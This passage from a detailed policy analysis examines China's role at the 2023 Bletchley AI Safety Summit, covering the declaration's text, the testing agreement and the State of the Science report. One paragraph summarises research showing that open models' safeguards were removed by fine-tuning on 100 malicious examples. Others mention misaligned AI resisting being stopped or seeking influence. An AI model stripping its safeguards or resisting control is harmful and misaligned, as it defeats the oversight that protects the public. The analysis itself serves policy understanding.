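### "Equal rights" and the chip controls

Bill Drexel, the Washington analyst who had commented on the Chinese scientists' paper, thought that Wu's remark about the right to develop AI alluded to the American chip controls. There are good reasons to agree. The October controls were 15 days old, and the minister responsible for them was on the same stage. In June, Wu himself had named computing power among the advantages that might decide who commanded future development. The Initiative's passage on equal rights also goes straight on to condemn coercive measures, so a listener who knew the text could infer that Wu was alluding to them. Triolo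 thought the document took a "not-too-veiled shot" at the export controls.

The wording of the speech gives Drexel less support. Henshall quotes Wu as saying that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology". Coulter and Sandle give the same sentence as a paraphrase, then quote the translated speech, in which countries have equal rights "regardless of their size and scale". The paraphrase could be the complaint of a country that has been refused something, but the translated words sound more like an appeal on behalf of countries smaller than China.

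The Initiative's phrase "social system" is missing from the quotations, though it would have applied more obviously to China's quarrel with the United States. Wu may have left it out deliberately, or the translator may have dropped it. "Size and scale" may also just be a loose translation of "size, strength".

Chinese reports presented the speech as an appeal on behalf of developing countries. On the day of the speech, *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England* (Xing, 2023) cited a China Central Television report that Wu would promote the Initiative and raise the concerns of the Global South. Gale and Xing's China Daily report also emphasises a larger say for those countries. Because these reports come from state media, they are better evidence of how Beijing wanted people to understand Wu than of everything he had in mind.

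The two readings are compatible. If restrictions on technology are unfair to every country that lacks it, China's complaint becomes one that many other governments share, and Triolo found both the appeal to the Global South and the attack on export controls in the Initiative. Wu was repeating a formula that already served both purposes. It is doubtful that he aimed it at Raimondo in particular. If he had, one would expect him to have continued with the Initiative's lines about exclusive groups and coercive measures. Reporters would have had good reason to quote such a passage, but none is reported. NBC DFW's story covers the chip dispute in some detail as background but attributes no complaint about it to Wu.

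Xi has since been more direct. In a July 2026 speech, he again called for people-centred AI, open-source collaboration and human control, but also opposed the "overstretching" of national security, according to the Henan provincial government's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026).

### The call for open source

Drexel heard a second disagreement with the West in Wu's speech, over the open release of AI models. Releasing a model openly means publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and train it further, and the developer cannot recall it. Drexel said open release had historically been the norm and that China benefited from it, but that some people in the West were moving away from it because they feared misuse of the most powerful models.

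Concordia describes an experiment shortly before the summit in which a team from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara further trained open models, including Meta's Llama 2 and two Chinese ones, on just 100 malicious examples. After an hour of training on a single processor, the models produced harmful content but remained useful for ordinary tasks. The safeguards developers had built into open models therefore offered little protection against somebody determined to remove them.

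China had a practical interest in open models. Triolo notes that Alibaba and Baidu offered Llama 2 to customers through their cloud services and that several Chinese developers had released their own models. Adapting an existing model takes far less computing power than training a large one, so open release was especially valuable to companies that could not buy the best chips, and would have helped them more than a general recognition of equal rights.

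Still, Drexel inferred a lot from one sentence. Wu asked for "AI technologies" to be open, which could mean programming tools and small models as much as the most powerful systems. But he is not reported to have made an exception for dangerous models, although the Chinese scientists who signed the Ditchley statement had called a day earlier for compulsory registration of powerful models, including open-source copies. Beijing may not have decided its own position. Triolo, writing after the summit, thought it was still unclear what position the government would take on the open release of advanced models.

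## What the declaration says and what China agreed to

China had already agreed to the Bletchley Declaration when Wu Zhaohui spoke on 1 November. Donelan, who spoke before him, told the delegates that they had done "so much work in advance of arriving" and that Britain had published the text that morning. The Independent's *'World-first' Bletchley declaration on AI safety agreed ahead of summit* (2023) reported her announcement before noon. *UK, US, China sign AI safety pledge at UK summit* (2023), an AFP story in The Star, says that Britain opened the event by publishing the declaration.

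Henshall instead writes that the United States and China signed "later that day", after the opening session. This is probably a mistake, since his article appeared two days later and the reports from the day itself match Donelan's speech. The governments must have settled the wording between 16 October, the date of the leaked draft, and the morning of 1 November. British officials had aimed for 25 October, but it is not known whether they met that deadline. Wu's speech came too late to affect the text, so China would have had to raise any objections privately beforehand.

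### Opportunities and everyday risks

The first three paragraphs of the declaration are about AI in general. Governments affirm that people "should" (the October draft had "must") design and use AI in a way that is safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. They want AI to improve health, education, food security, science and clean energy, and to help meet the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, which is the text's only mention of the UN.

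The third paragraph covers the everyday risks that Britain had largely left to other forums. Governments recognise a need to address fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and "appropriate human oversight", among other things, and note the risk of manipulated or deceptive content. They call all these issues "critically important". China already had binding rules on several of them, so little in this paragraph was new to its regulators.

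### The risk paragraph

The fourth paragraph starts by defining frontier AI much as Britain did, based on the most advanced models of the day. The definition sets no threshold for computing power and names no companies. China, like any other signatory, could therefore accept it without deciding whether its own companies' models, such as Alibaba's or Baidu's, qualified.

Governments then agree that "substantial risks may arise" in two ways. The first is "potential intentional misuse". The text does not specify by whom, so it could be a criminal, a terrorist or a government. The second is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. A misaligned system might misinterpret an instruction, or it might pursue a goal of its own and resist attempts to stop it. The phrase covers both, so a government could accept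 it while believing that only misinterpretation was realistic.

The October draft that Milligan and Deutsch reported on was blunter. It included a passage on systems seeking more influence for themselves, which clearly describes AI working against people, and it called misuse and loss of control the most significant risks at the frontier. The final version omits both the passage and the ranking. It also avoids the word "dangerous". "Most dangerous capabilities" became "most significant capabilities", and "potentially dangerous" became "potentially harmful". The UK government's press release still referred to "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities", perhaps because officials had based it on an earlier draft.

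There is no evidence that China, or any other particular government, asked for these changes. More than two dozen governments had to accept the text, and any of them might have found the draft alarmist. The European Union is less likely to have asked for the change on control, because Milligan and Deutsch report that it wanted attention to the loss of control over advanced systems. Even if China did try to soften the paragraph, the final version kept the draft's strongest word, "catastrophic".

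The governments say these risks arise partly because the capabilities of frontier models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. These are broad fields, and the text does not mention pathogens, attacks on infrastructure, or the chemical and nuclear threats that Clifford had heard about in Beijing. The governments add in the same sentence that frontier systems may amplify disinformation, which was much closer to the Cyberspace Administration's daily work than biotechnology was.

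The next sentence is the best known: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". "Potential" means only that such harm is possible. The governments do not estimate how likely it is or when it might happen, and they do not define a catastrophe, which could be anything from a long power failure to a pandemic. The word "unintentional" is important because it means China accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe nobody wanted, as well as one that a criminal or an enemy had planned.

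The declaration does not mention extinction or existential risk. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that it did not even allude to an AI takeover, and graded the wording "maybe B+". A day earlier, the Chinese and Western scientists who had met at Ditchley Park had warned of an existential risk to humanity within decades, so China's government endorsed a much weaker claim than some of its most eminent scientists did.

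The paragraph ends by calling it "especially urgent" to deepen understanding of the risks and "of actions to address them". Read literally, the urgency applies to understanding those actions rather than taking them.

Some early descriptions of the paragraph differ from its wording. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, welcomed a consensus that future developments could cause catastrophic harm "if safety is not made a priority". The declaration contains no such condition and does not limit the danger to future systems.

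In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that the declaration dealt with risks extending to "losing control of AI completely", which is much starker than the declaration's own phrase, "issues of control". Chinese leaders later moved closer to Sunak's language. By October 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for safety measures to prevent a loss of control.

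### Commitments and qualifications

The rest of the declaration deals with what governments and companies should do. The governments made four main commitments:

- to identify the risks they are all concerned about and build a shared scientific understanding of them, which they will maintain as AI becomes more capable;
- to develop their own risk-based policies, including ways to evaluate models, tools for safety testing and more expertise in the public sector;
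- to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety";
- to keep up a global dialogue and meet again in 2024.

Michael Frank of CSIS called the document "a statement of intent", which fits the loose wording of these commitments. National policies appear under an "agenda" that "will focus on" certain subjects, with no deadline or minimum standard. A week later, the British government described the commitments in modest terms, telling Parliament that countries had committed to "further collaborate" on a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

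Some coverage made the commitments sound firmer than they were. AFP reported in The Star that the countries had agreed in the declaration to "collectively manage potential risks through a new joint global effort", but those words come from the British press release. In the declaration itself, governments resolve to work mostly through existing forums.

The declaration says that companies developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making it safe, including through safety testing and evaluations. The governments also "encourage" everyone relevant to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. Ó hÉigeartaigh approved of this emphasis and thought the developers' home governments were also responsible. On that reading, Beijing would share responsibility for Chinese models, but the declaration mentions only "actors developing frontier AI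 capabilities".

The Bletchley Declaration qualifies almost all of its commitments, using "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. One of these phrases makes a large difference to the commitment on frontier risks, where governments resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They agree to study the risks, but each can decide for itself whether action is appropriate.

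The declaration uses the phrase "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" twice, first for how countries classify risks and then for their policies, which "may differ" on that basis. A government could cite this phrase to defend almost any domestic system, including China's controls on content. The Global AI Governance Initiative had similarly asked for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries".

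However, China may not have been the one to insist on this. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that many participants affirmed that countries could make their rules compatible without making them uniform, and gave the same two reasons. The passage on classifying risks resembles the Initiative's "tiered and category-based management", but it would also have suited the European Union, which was negotiating its AI Act and wanted the summit's approach to be consistent with it.

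A third qualification concerns where countries will cooperate. The declaration refers five times to existing forums and "other relevant initiatives". This wording avoided a choice between the G7, the UN and Britain's new series of summits, so every government could keep supporting the forum it preferred. China could count its own Initiative among the relevant ones, and the chair's summary lists it among the national and regional efforts that participants had mentioned.

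### What the text leaves out

The declaration does not require companies to submit models for testing, publish their results or hold back a model that fails. Donelan told AFP that the summit "isn't designed to produce a blueprint for global legislation". On 2 November a smaller group of countries and companies agreed on a plan for testing new models, but the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among them.

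The declaration also does not mention chips, export controls or computing power, though all three affected who could build frontier models. According to the chair's summary, some unnamed participants considered access to resources such as data and computing power one of the most critical enablers of AI safety. The summary is Britain's account of the discussions, so China is not bound to agree with it.

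The declaration also does not mention military AI, which was not a main subject on either day, according to the chair's summary. The declaration therefore placed no restraint on how the American or Chinese armed forces used AI, and it left out the Initiative's request that major countries be prudent about military AI.

### The declaration beside China's own text

The recent Global AI Governance Initiative is a good guide to what China wanted from an international text at the time. The quotations below are from the official English version that China submitted.

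| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Global AI Governance Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "appropriate human oversight"; a warning about "issues of control" | developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
| Catastrophic risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" |
| Human rights | three mentions, one of them with "fundamental freedoms" | "the rights and interests of humanity" |
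| Development gap | help for developing countries to build AI capacity | similar help, plus more "representation and voice" |
| Technology barriers | no mention | opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" |
| Exclusive groups | no objection; accepts "plurilateral" collaboration | opposes "forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries |
| Testing | developers responsible for testing; governments to work on tools and metrics | "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" |

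The largest addition to China's position was catastrophic risk, which the Initiative had left out. By signing the declaration, China accepted that the most advanced models were a special category, that biotechnology and cybersecurity were particular concerns, and that these models could cause catastrophic harm.

China did not repeat the Bletchley Declaration's language on catastrophic harm in its later proposals to other countries. The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, issued in July 2024, attaches great importance to AI safety, "especially to data security and privacy protection", but does not mention catastrophic harm. Neither does China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance. However, a 2025 framework from bodies under the Cyberspace Administration discusses extreme risks at length.

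The Initiative is stricter than the declaration on human control. It requires that AI "always" remain under control, while the governments at Bletchley only identified a risk and called for "appropriate" oversight. China could endorse the British wording on this point without going beyond what Xi Jinping had already proposed. Unlike the Initiative, the declaration includes a brief explanation of why control might fail.

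The declaration's references to human rights require little of the governments that signed it. The governments welcome past efforts to protect human rights, hope that AI will help people enjoy them and recognise that their protection "needs to be addressed". No government promises to change how it uses AI in policing or surveillance. The references still look like a concession by China, since the Initiative does not use the term "human rights". But the Initiative does list democracy and freedom among "humanity's common values", so China was already willing to endorse such words in general terms.

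Accepting the word "plurilateral", which describes cooperation among several countries that is not open to all, was a less noticeable concession. In the passage on scientific research, governments support a network that "encompasses and complements existing and new multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration". China agreed to a text that treats work in smaller groups as normal, two weeks after it had condemned groups that exclude others. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because China's objection in the Initiative was to groups that obstruct other countries' development. Still, the passage would make it harder for China to complain that allies were sharing safety research among themselves.

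China gained the most in the declaration's language on development. Governments noted the importance of "bridging the digital divide" and welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and "address the development gap". These commitments overlap with the Initiative and with what Wu said at the summit. However, the declaration does not give developing countries a larger say in AI governance or recognise an equal right to develop AI.

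The declaration also omits China's call for open-source technology and its objections to supply restrictions, which the United States could hardly have accepted two weeks after tightening its chip controls. It does not include the UN institution that China wanted either. Frank notes that South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, also called for an international AI organisation under the UN on the first day of the summit.

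### What "signed" means

British ministers and many reporters said that countries had signed the declaration. Sunak told the summit that it "was signed by every single nation represented". The Australian Government and the written statement to Parliament used the same verb. But in the chair's summary, countries "agreed to" the declaration, and James and Suleiman wrote for Reuters that Britain had published a text "agreed with" those countries.

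The law firm Burness Paull wrote in a commentary on the summit that Raimondo and Wu joined Donelan on stage to sign the declaration. The three did appear together, but Donelan's speech suggests that there was nothing left to sign, since the governments had already agreed to the text and Britain had published it. The law firm may have mistaken the joint appearance for a signing.

The published version only lists the countries represented, so other evidence is needed to show that China consented. The title describes the declaration as one "by Countries Attending", the commitments use "we", and Britain publicly counted China among the countries that had agreed. The Carnegie Endowment also says that China's leaders now repeatedly praise Bletchley's role in AI governance, which they would be unlikely to do if Britain had used China's name without permission.

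Signing a treaty is often only the first of two steps, and the state is not formally bound until it ratifies. The Bletchley Declaration has no second step, so China did not have to decide later whether to be bound. By contrast, China signed the UN agreement on marine life in the high seas on 20 September 2023, the first day it could, but did not deposit its instrument of ratification until December 2025, according to The Star's *China deposits with UN its instrument of ratification* (2025). By then 144 countries had signed that agreement but only 80 had taken the second step.

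The number of signatories varies between reports mainly because of the European Union. The UK government's original list had 29 names, 28 countries and the EU:

- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.
- **Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States.
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.
- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, along with the European Union.
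- **Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

Henshall's figure of 29 countries includes the EU. According to a note under the list, "countries" includes international organisations acting within their powers. New Zealand was added later, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU. Russia is not on the list.

### The claim about 2018

Sim wrote in the South China Morning Post (*AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*) that the last international agreement both China and the United States had signed before the Bletchley Declaration was a 2018 agreement on unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean.

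The claim is wrong. The United States signed the high seas agreement on the same day as China, six weeks before the summit, as Bottollier-Depois (2023) reported for AFP. The claim is wrong even if it is limited to non-binding texts, because both countries had signed a call to action on the responsible military use of AI at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. The South China Morning Post had itself carried a Reuters story about this, *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

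The Hague text resembled the Bletchley Declaration in several ways. More than 60 countries signed it, it was not legally binding, and critics complained that it failed to address concerns such as AI-guided drones. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), the participants wanted to put responsible military AI higher on the political agenda. The United States presented its own framework at the conference, while China recommended working through the UN. The two governments had already endorsed a general statement about AI while disagreeing about where to negotiate the rules.

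Donelan made the narrower claim that the declaration was the first international statement on frontier AI. This is consistent with the Hague text, which was about military AI. Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre, whom Sim interviewed, called the declaration "very significant" because the two largest technology powers had put their differences aside. His argument does not depend on the mistake about 2018, but it needs qualifying because the declaration left out the chip controls, the two governments' main difference over AI.

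## Where China was on 2 November

On the second day of the summit, Britain held two meetings of governments at the same time. According to the UK government's programme of 16 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" to discuss the risks of emerging AI, while Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan would "reconvene international counterparts to agree next steps". The programme did not name the countries in either group. China's science ministry and Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, both later said that China took part in Donelan's meeting. There is no good evidence that it took part in Sunak's.

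### The two meetings

Clifford gave the clearest account of 2 November in his evidence to MPs on 8 November (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Sunak chaired a session on security cooperation "with like-minded countries only". Britain invited ministers from all 28 countries to the other session, and China "participated fully" in it. These ministers met without the companies, and their main result was agreement on the State of the Science report, a review of existing research on frontier AI.

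The guests at the leaders' session included US Vice President Kamala Harris and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, an Associated Press report (Kinnard, 2023), also mentions politicians from Italy, Germany, France and Australia, and the United Nations. "Like-minded" was a loose description, since the UN represents China as much as it does Britain.

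The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) also includes summaries of three roundtables held that day. The summaries don't name any participating countries. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden chaired a roundtable on priorities for the next five years, and Donelan chaired one on future collaboration. She and Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired the third, which was mostly about using AI for public services, health and development.

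The roundtable that Donelan chaired alone is the best match for the meeting Clifford described. Participants discussed the State of the Science report and agreed that countries should nominate representatives to the report's advisory panel. They also discussed election disinformation and deepfakes, which worried some ministers. China already had rules on synthetic media, so Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who led its delegation, would have had something to contribute. However, the summary does not attribute any remark to a particular government. Clifford did not say which roundtable Wu joined, and Wu may have attended more than one.

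Britain was slow to publish anything more precise. In January 2024 the Labour MP Andrew Western asked for the names of the attendees. The UK government referred him to its existing list of governments and organisations and said it would publish a more detailed one once it had dealt with data protection requirements.

### Reports that China was absent

The first reports said China had missed the whole day. On 2 November Sandle, Coulter and James wrote for Reuters that China's representatives "were not included in the second day of talks". Kinnard wrote that China "did not attend the second day". The Guardian reported more narrowly that Britain had not invited Chinese officials to the more sensitive talks.

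The reporters' impression is understandable. Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, and Britain did not list China among the countries in its statement on testing AI models. Sunak's meeting also drew most of the attention because it had the most prominent guests.

On 3 November the science ministry told Reuters that Wu had been present on the second day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* described the occasion as a "top-level ministerial meeting" and said that nobody had previously reported China's participation. Despite the headline, the story does not place Wu in the leaders' session. When Reuters asked why he had been missing from the public events, the ministry referred it to the British department responsible. A British government spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries.

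Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, called the outcome a "strange compromise" in The Wire China on 12 November. Britain had admitted Wu to the ministerial meeting but left him out of the like-minded session and the photograph. Triolo placed the like-minded session later in the day, but the programme listed the two meetings in parallel. They may have overlapped, or only the photograph may have come later.

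The Guardian's report is compatible with the accounts from the science ministry, Clifford and Triolo, because Britain could have invited China to one meeting and not to another. The unqualified statements from Reuters and the Associated Press are true of the leaders' session, but if Wu was at the ministerial meeting, they are wrong about the day as a whole.

Wu was very probably at the summit on 2 November. Both governments had some interest in saying so. The science ministry would not have wanted Wu to look snubbed, and Clifford was defending a summit he had helped to organise. But ministers from more than two dozen other countries could have contradicted a false claim. *Chinese Representatives Attend the AI Safety Summit*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet Pandaily, also places Wu at the summit on both days. It adds that he held bilateral talks with other countries, but does not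 name them or give a date.

Britain and South Korea divided the guests in the same way at their summit in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the organisers followed the Bletchley invitation list, "including inviting China to only the ministerial meeting".

### Whether the plan changed

Clifford told the MPs that Britain had always intended to have one session for like-minded countries and another for everyone, and that this "was not a change of plan". A few minutes earlier he had given a slightly different account, saying that Britain first decided to make the opening day broad and inclusive, then added a ministerial track on the second day after realising how much there was to discuss.

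The evidence from before the summit fits this second version better. In September, after newspapers had reported that Sunak might restrict China to the first day, Dowden told the Financial Times that Britain was still "working through" the exact nature of China's participation. Triolo also thought Britain had originally meant to leave China out of the second day. The like-minded session may well have been fixed from the start, as Clifford said, with the ministerial meeting added later. If so, China ended up with more of the summit than Britain had first planned to offer. Britain had settled on both sessions by 16 October, when it published the programme, ten days before Dowden confirmed that China was coming.

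### The safety testing statement

The leaders' session produced a short statement about testing new AI models. The UK Government named ten countries in it (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), along with the European Union and ten companies (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI).

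Clifford counted nine developers, presumably because Google owns DeepMind. Seven of them had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House earlier in the year. Britain added Mistral, a young French company that favoured open models, and Elon Musk's xAI.

Until then, developers had mostly tested their own models. Clifford cited OpenAI, which finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, largely internally. He thought this was responsible but saw two weaknesses in relying on it. Companies did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, and OpenAI now had competitors, so it would be under much more pressure to release its next model early.

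In the safety testing statement, governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, for capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society. They planned to build up their own testing capacity, exchange staff, and work towards shared methods and eventually shared standards. They also planned to share results, when it was safe to do so, with other countries where a model would be deployed.

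The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next versions of their models, according to the chair's summary from the UK Government. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do some of this work and wanted its tests ready for the models expected in 2024.

This was no more binding than the Bletchley Declaration, though Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" in his closing speech. The participants set no standard that a model had to meet, and the companies did not promise to withhold a model that did badly in testing. Clifford told MPs that in theory the parties could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith. Britain was not asking for the models' weights at that stage, and its testers would mainly use the versions the public would get.

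### "Aligned interests"

In the passage on outside evaluations, governments say they will work with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". They do not define aligned interests. Clifford's evidence suggests they meant the "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation" that the countries in the room shared, since the tests would involve national security agencies.

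Testers have to draw on what their government knows about biological attacks to find out whether a model could help somebody plan one. If the model does well, the results describe a way to do harm, at least until the developer fixes the problem. Britain did not cooperate broadly with China on security, so it was unlikely to share either the methods or the results.

Clifford also said that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and that no Western AI company served customers inside it, so the companies were "in two separate universes". On this view, each government could test the companies under its jurisdiction, and China would deal with its own.

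This was an oversimplification even in 2023. As Triolo noted, Alibaba and Baidu were offering Llama 2 through their cloud services, and its developer, Meta, was one of the companies behind the safety testing statement. China therefore had some interest in what Western governments learned about Meta's next model. Read literally, the promise to share results with countries where a model "will be deployed" might even have covered China, but the governments would share results only where they considered it safe to do so.

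The text does not permanently exclude China. The participants hoped to expand their cooperation to "further countries" and to help developing countries build the capacity to test. Clifford thought Chinese companies were unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, but he hoped the two regimes' standards would converge.

When the Conservative MP Aaron Bell asked what China had said about testing models, Clifford answered that Chinese regulation was already "much more stringent" than anything in the West. He attributed this partly to China's lack of free speech, which required it to lock models down more tightly, but added that he was not an expert on the subject. His answer only partly addressed the question, because the Chinese rules dealt mainly with unacceptable content, while the new agreement was about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

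Some British announcements were unclear about who had agreed to the plan. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, credited it to "leading AI nations", although in June the government had ranked China second in AI. The press release includes supportive comments from eight governments and the European Commission's president, but none from China. In a statement to the UK Parliament a week later, the government listed the testing agreement among measures agreed by "an unprecedented range of attendees". It did not attribute the commitments to "participating countries", a group that excluded China, until further down in the statement.

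### Left out or unwilling

Early coverage often suggested that China had refused to join the agreement on testing, though a country may also be absent from an agreement because nobody asked it to join. Reuters wrote that the science ministry had declined to say why China "did not agree to the proposal" on testing. Triolo wrote that Alibaba and Tencent, the two Chinese companies at the summit, "did not back" the agreement. Bell asked Clifford what disagreements had left China "unable to sign up".

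Clifford replied that "there was no disagreement". The organisers had decided early on not to discuss a testing agreement with China. The second day also had a separate invitation list for companies, which included no Chinese ones. If Clifford is right, Britain never offered the agreement to China or its companies, so they did not turn it down.

The ministry's refusal to explain does not show whether China rejected the testing plan on principle. If it had, officials might have been expected to give the reason, but they may have preferred to avoid a public argument just after signing the declaration. Clifford's account is more useful because he helped to organise the summit and answered the question directly. It also fits what Sandle and colleagues reported from Sunak's press conference on 2 November, where a journalist asked why Britain had not invited China to discuss testing and Sunak did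 not dispute the premise.

Britain does not seem to have offered China a testing agreement, and China might have refused if it had. Triolo thought Beijing would probably see voluntary testing schemes as "branded" by the United States or like-minded countries, and doubted that it would let Chinese companies join them. He also thought the American chip controls were a strong obstacle to any such cooperation. A testing agreement would have required Chinese developers to open their models to allies of the government that was restricting their access to chips.

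### The proposed reasons

Britain's public explanations were brief. On 1 November, the day before the meetings, Dowden told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would be working together in some sessions, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join", Reuters reported. At his press conference, Sunak defended including China in only part of the event, linking this to a policy of engaging with China where possible while protecting Britain against risks. He said Britain had wanted China to attend, take part and sign the declaration, and China had done all three.

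*China* (Scully, 2023), a technology minister's written answer of 17 October to a parliamentary question, had already set out the three elements of the policy Sunak mentioned. Britain would protect its institutions and infrastructure, "align with partners", and engage with China where this served the national interest. The two meetings on 2 November followed this policy fairly closely, as Britain engaged with China in Donelan's meeting and aligned with partners in Sunak's.

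Security is the best-supported explanation for China's exclusion from the leaders' session. It comes from someone who helped plan the session, and it fits an agreement under which governments would test models for threats to national security. Dowden's remark is also consistent with it, though he did not mention security in the words Reuters quoted.

Reuters also reported speculation that Britain wanted to present a united front. This overlaps with the security explanation, because countries that trust each other with sensitive information are also likely to want a common position. Triolo recalled that many like-minded governments had wanted to settle their own approach to frontier AI before deciding how to include China. Domestic politics may also have mattered. Some members of Sunak's party opposed inviting China at all, and a separate session made the invitation easier to defend, but neither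 Sunak nor Clifford gave this as a reason.

Wu's rank is a weaker explanation. Reuters suggested that diplomatic protocol may have played a part, since he was junior to other participants on the second day. That could help explain why he was not photographed beside Harris and von der Leyen, but not why China was missing from the safety testing statement, which was an agreement between governments. Dowden spoke about countries rather than individuals, and Britain had planned a session for like-minded countries before it knew whom China would send. The organisers of the later Seoul summit also left China out of the leaders' session.

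The idea that China and Britain disagreed about testing has the least support. Wu himself had called for a system of testing based on risk levels the day before, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative includes the same proposal. China might well have objected to foreign governments testing Chinese models, but according to Clifford, the two sides did not get as far as discussing that.

Besides China, 17 countries that had signed the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the safety testing statement, including India, Brazil, Israel and Ukraine. Clifford described the included countries as "G7-plus-plus", meaning the seven large democracies and a few partners, so a country could be left out without having quarrelled with Britain. China was still a special case, because it was one of the few countries whose companies were building large models and a British minister had publicly said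 that its presence might be inappropriate.

### China and the State of the Science report

China did join the other main agreement of 2 November. The UK government announced that day, in a statement titled *State of the Science Report* (2023), that the countries represented at Bletchley had agreed to support an independent report on frontier AI's capabilities and risks. The attached list of countries includes China. It also includes Mexico, which is not on the declaration's list, so Sunak's claim that every nation represented had signed the declaration was not quite right.

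Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had just co-signed two warnings with Chinese colleagues, to lead the work. He and a group of academics, supported by a British secretariat, would summarise existing research and identify what needed further study, but would not do new research or recommend policies. An advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries would comment on the work. Britain wanted the report published before the next summit.

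The idea came partly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments regular assessments of climate science. Clifford made the comparison cautiously, but thought governments also needed a near-consensus on the state of the technology before they could make progress together. Bell asked whether a report that 28 countries had to agree on would be immediately out of date. Clifford said this worry was one reason to hold the next summit in six months instead of a year, and that Bengio had been willing to work to that deadline.

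This was much easier to share with China than safety testing because it would use existing research, without requiring governments to reveal what their security agencies knew or companies to open their models. Governments also remained free to set their own policies. Clifford expected them to nominate mainly academics, without large commercial interests, so that all 28 countries could take part on equal terms.

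According to the UK Government's chair's summary, all the countries present welcomed the report, and their digital ministers committed to working on it together. This supports Clifford's statement that China "signed up to that" at the ministerial meeting. It also means Wu's presence on the second day had a practical result, even if nobody has published what he said there.

China followed up by nominating an expert to the panel. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, which presented the panel, named China among the countries involved. The membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, lists Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, as China's representative. He had signed the Ditchley Park statement just before the summit.

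Several other governments chose officials, despite Clifford's expectation. The American member in the 2025 list is a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and Singapore's member works for the country's media and technology regulator. By choosing a scientist, China got a representative who knew the research and did not have to share the science ministry's views. But the government nominated Yi, and his academy is a state institution.

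The panel's members advise Bengio on the report's content and promote its findings in their own countries. They do not write it, so Yi's membership does not prove that Beijing accepts everything in it. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government.

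## How Chinese state media reported the summit

Chinese state media covered Wu Zhaohui's visit from the first day, but not all of them reported that China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. On 1 November, *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, described the delegation's proposals but did not mention the declaration. A day later, Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) opened with the declaration and its warning of catastrophe.

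### Ten English-language items

Not every article in state-owned media is a government statement. A Xinhua report of what an official delegation said is close to an official account. An editorial gives the newspaper's own position, within limits set by the Communist Party. Columnists and quoted experts speak for themselves, though editors choose whom to publish and quote.

Ten English-language items from 1 to 7 November can be compared, and seven of them are news. Xinhua, Global Times and the international broadcaster CGTN published one each (CGTN's is *Chinese vice science minister leads delegation to AI Summit in UK*, 2023). China Daily published three: a short early item by Xing, a longer one by Gale and Xing, and a follow-up, Gale and Xing's *Countries pledge AI safety cooperation at UK summit* (2023). The seventh, Tang's *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (2023),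 comes from Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper.

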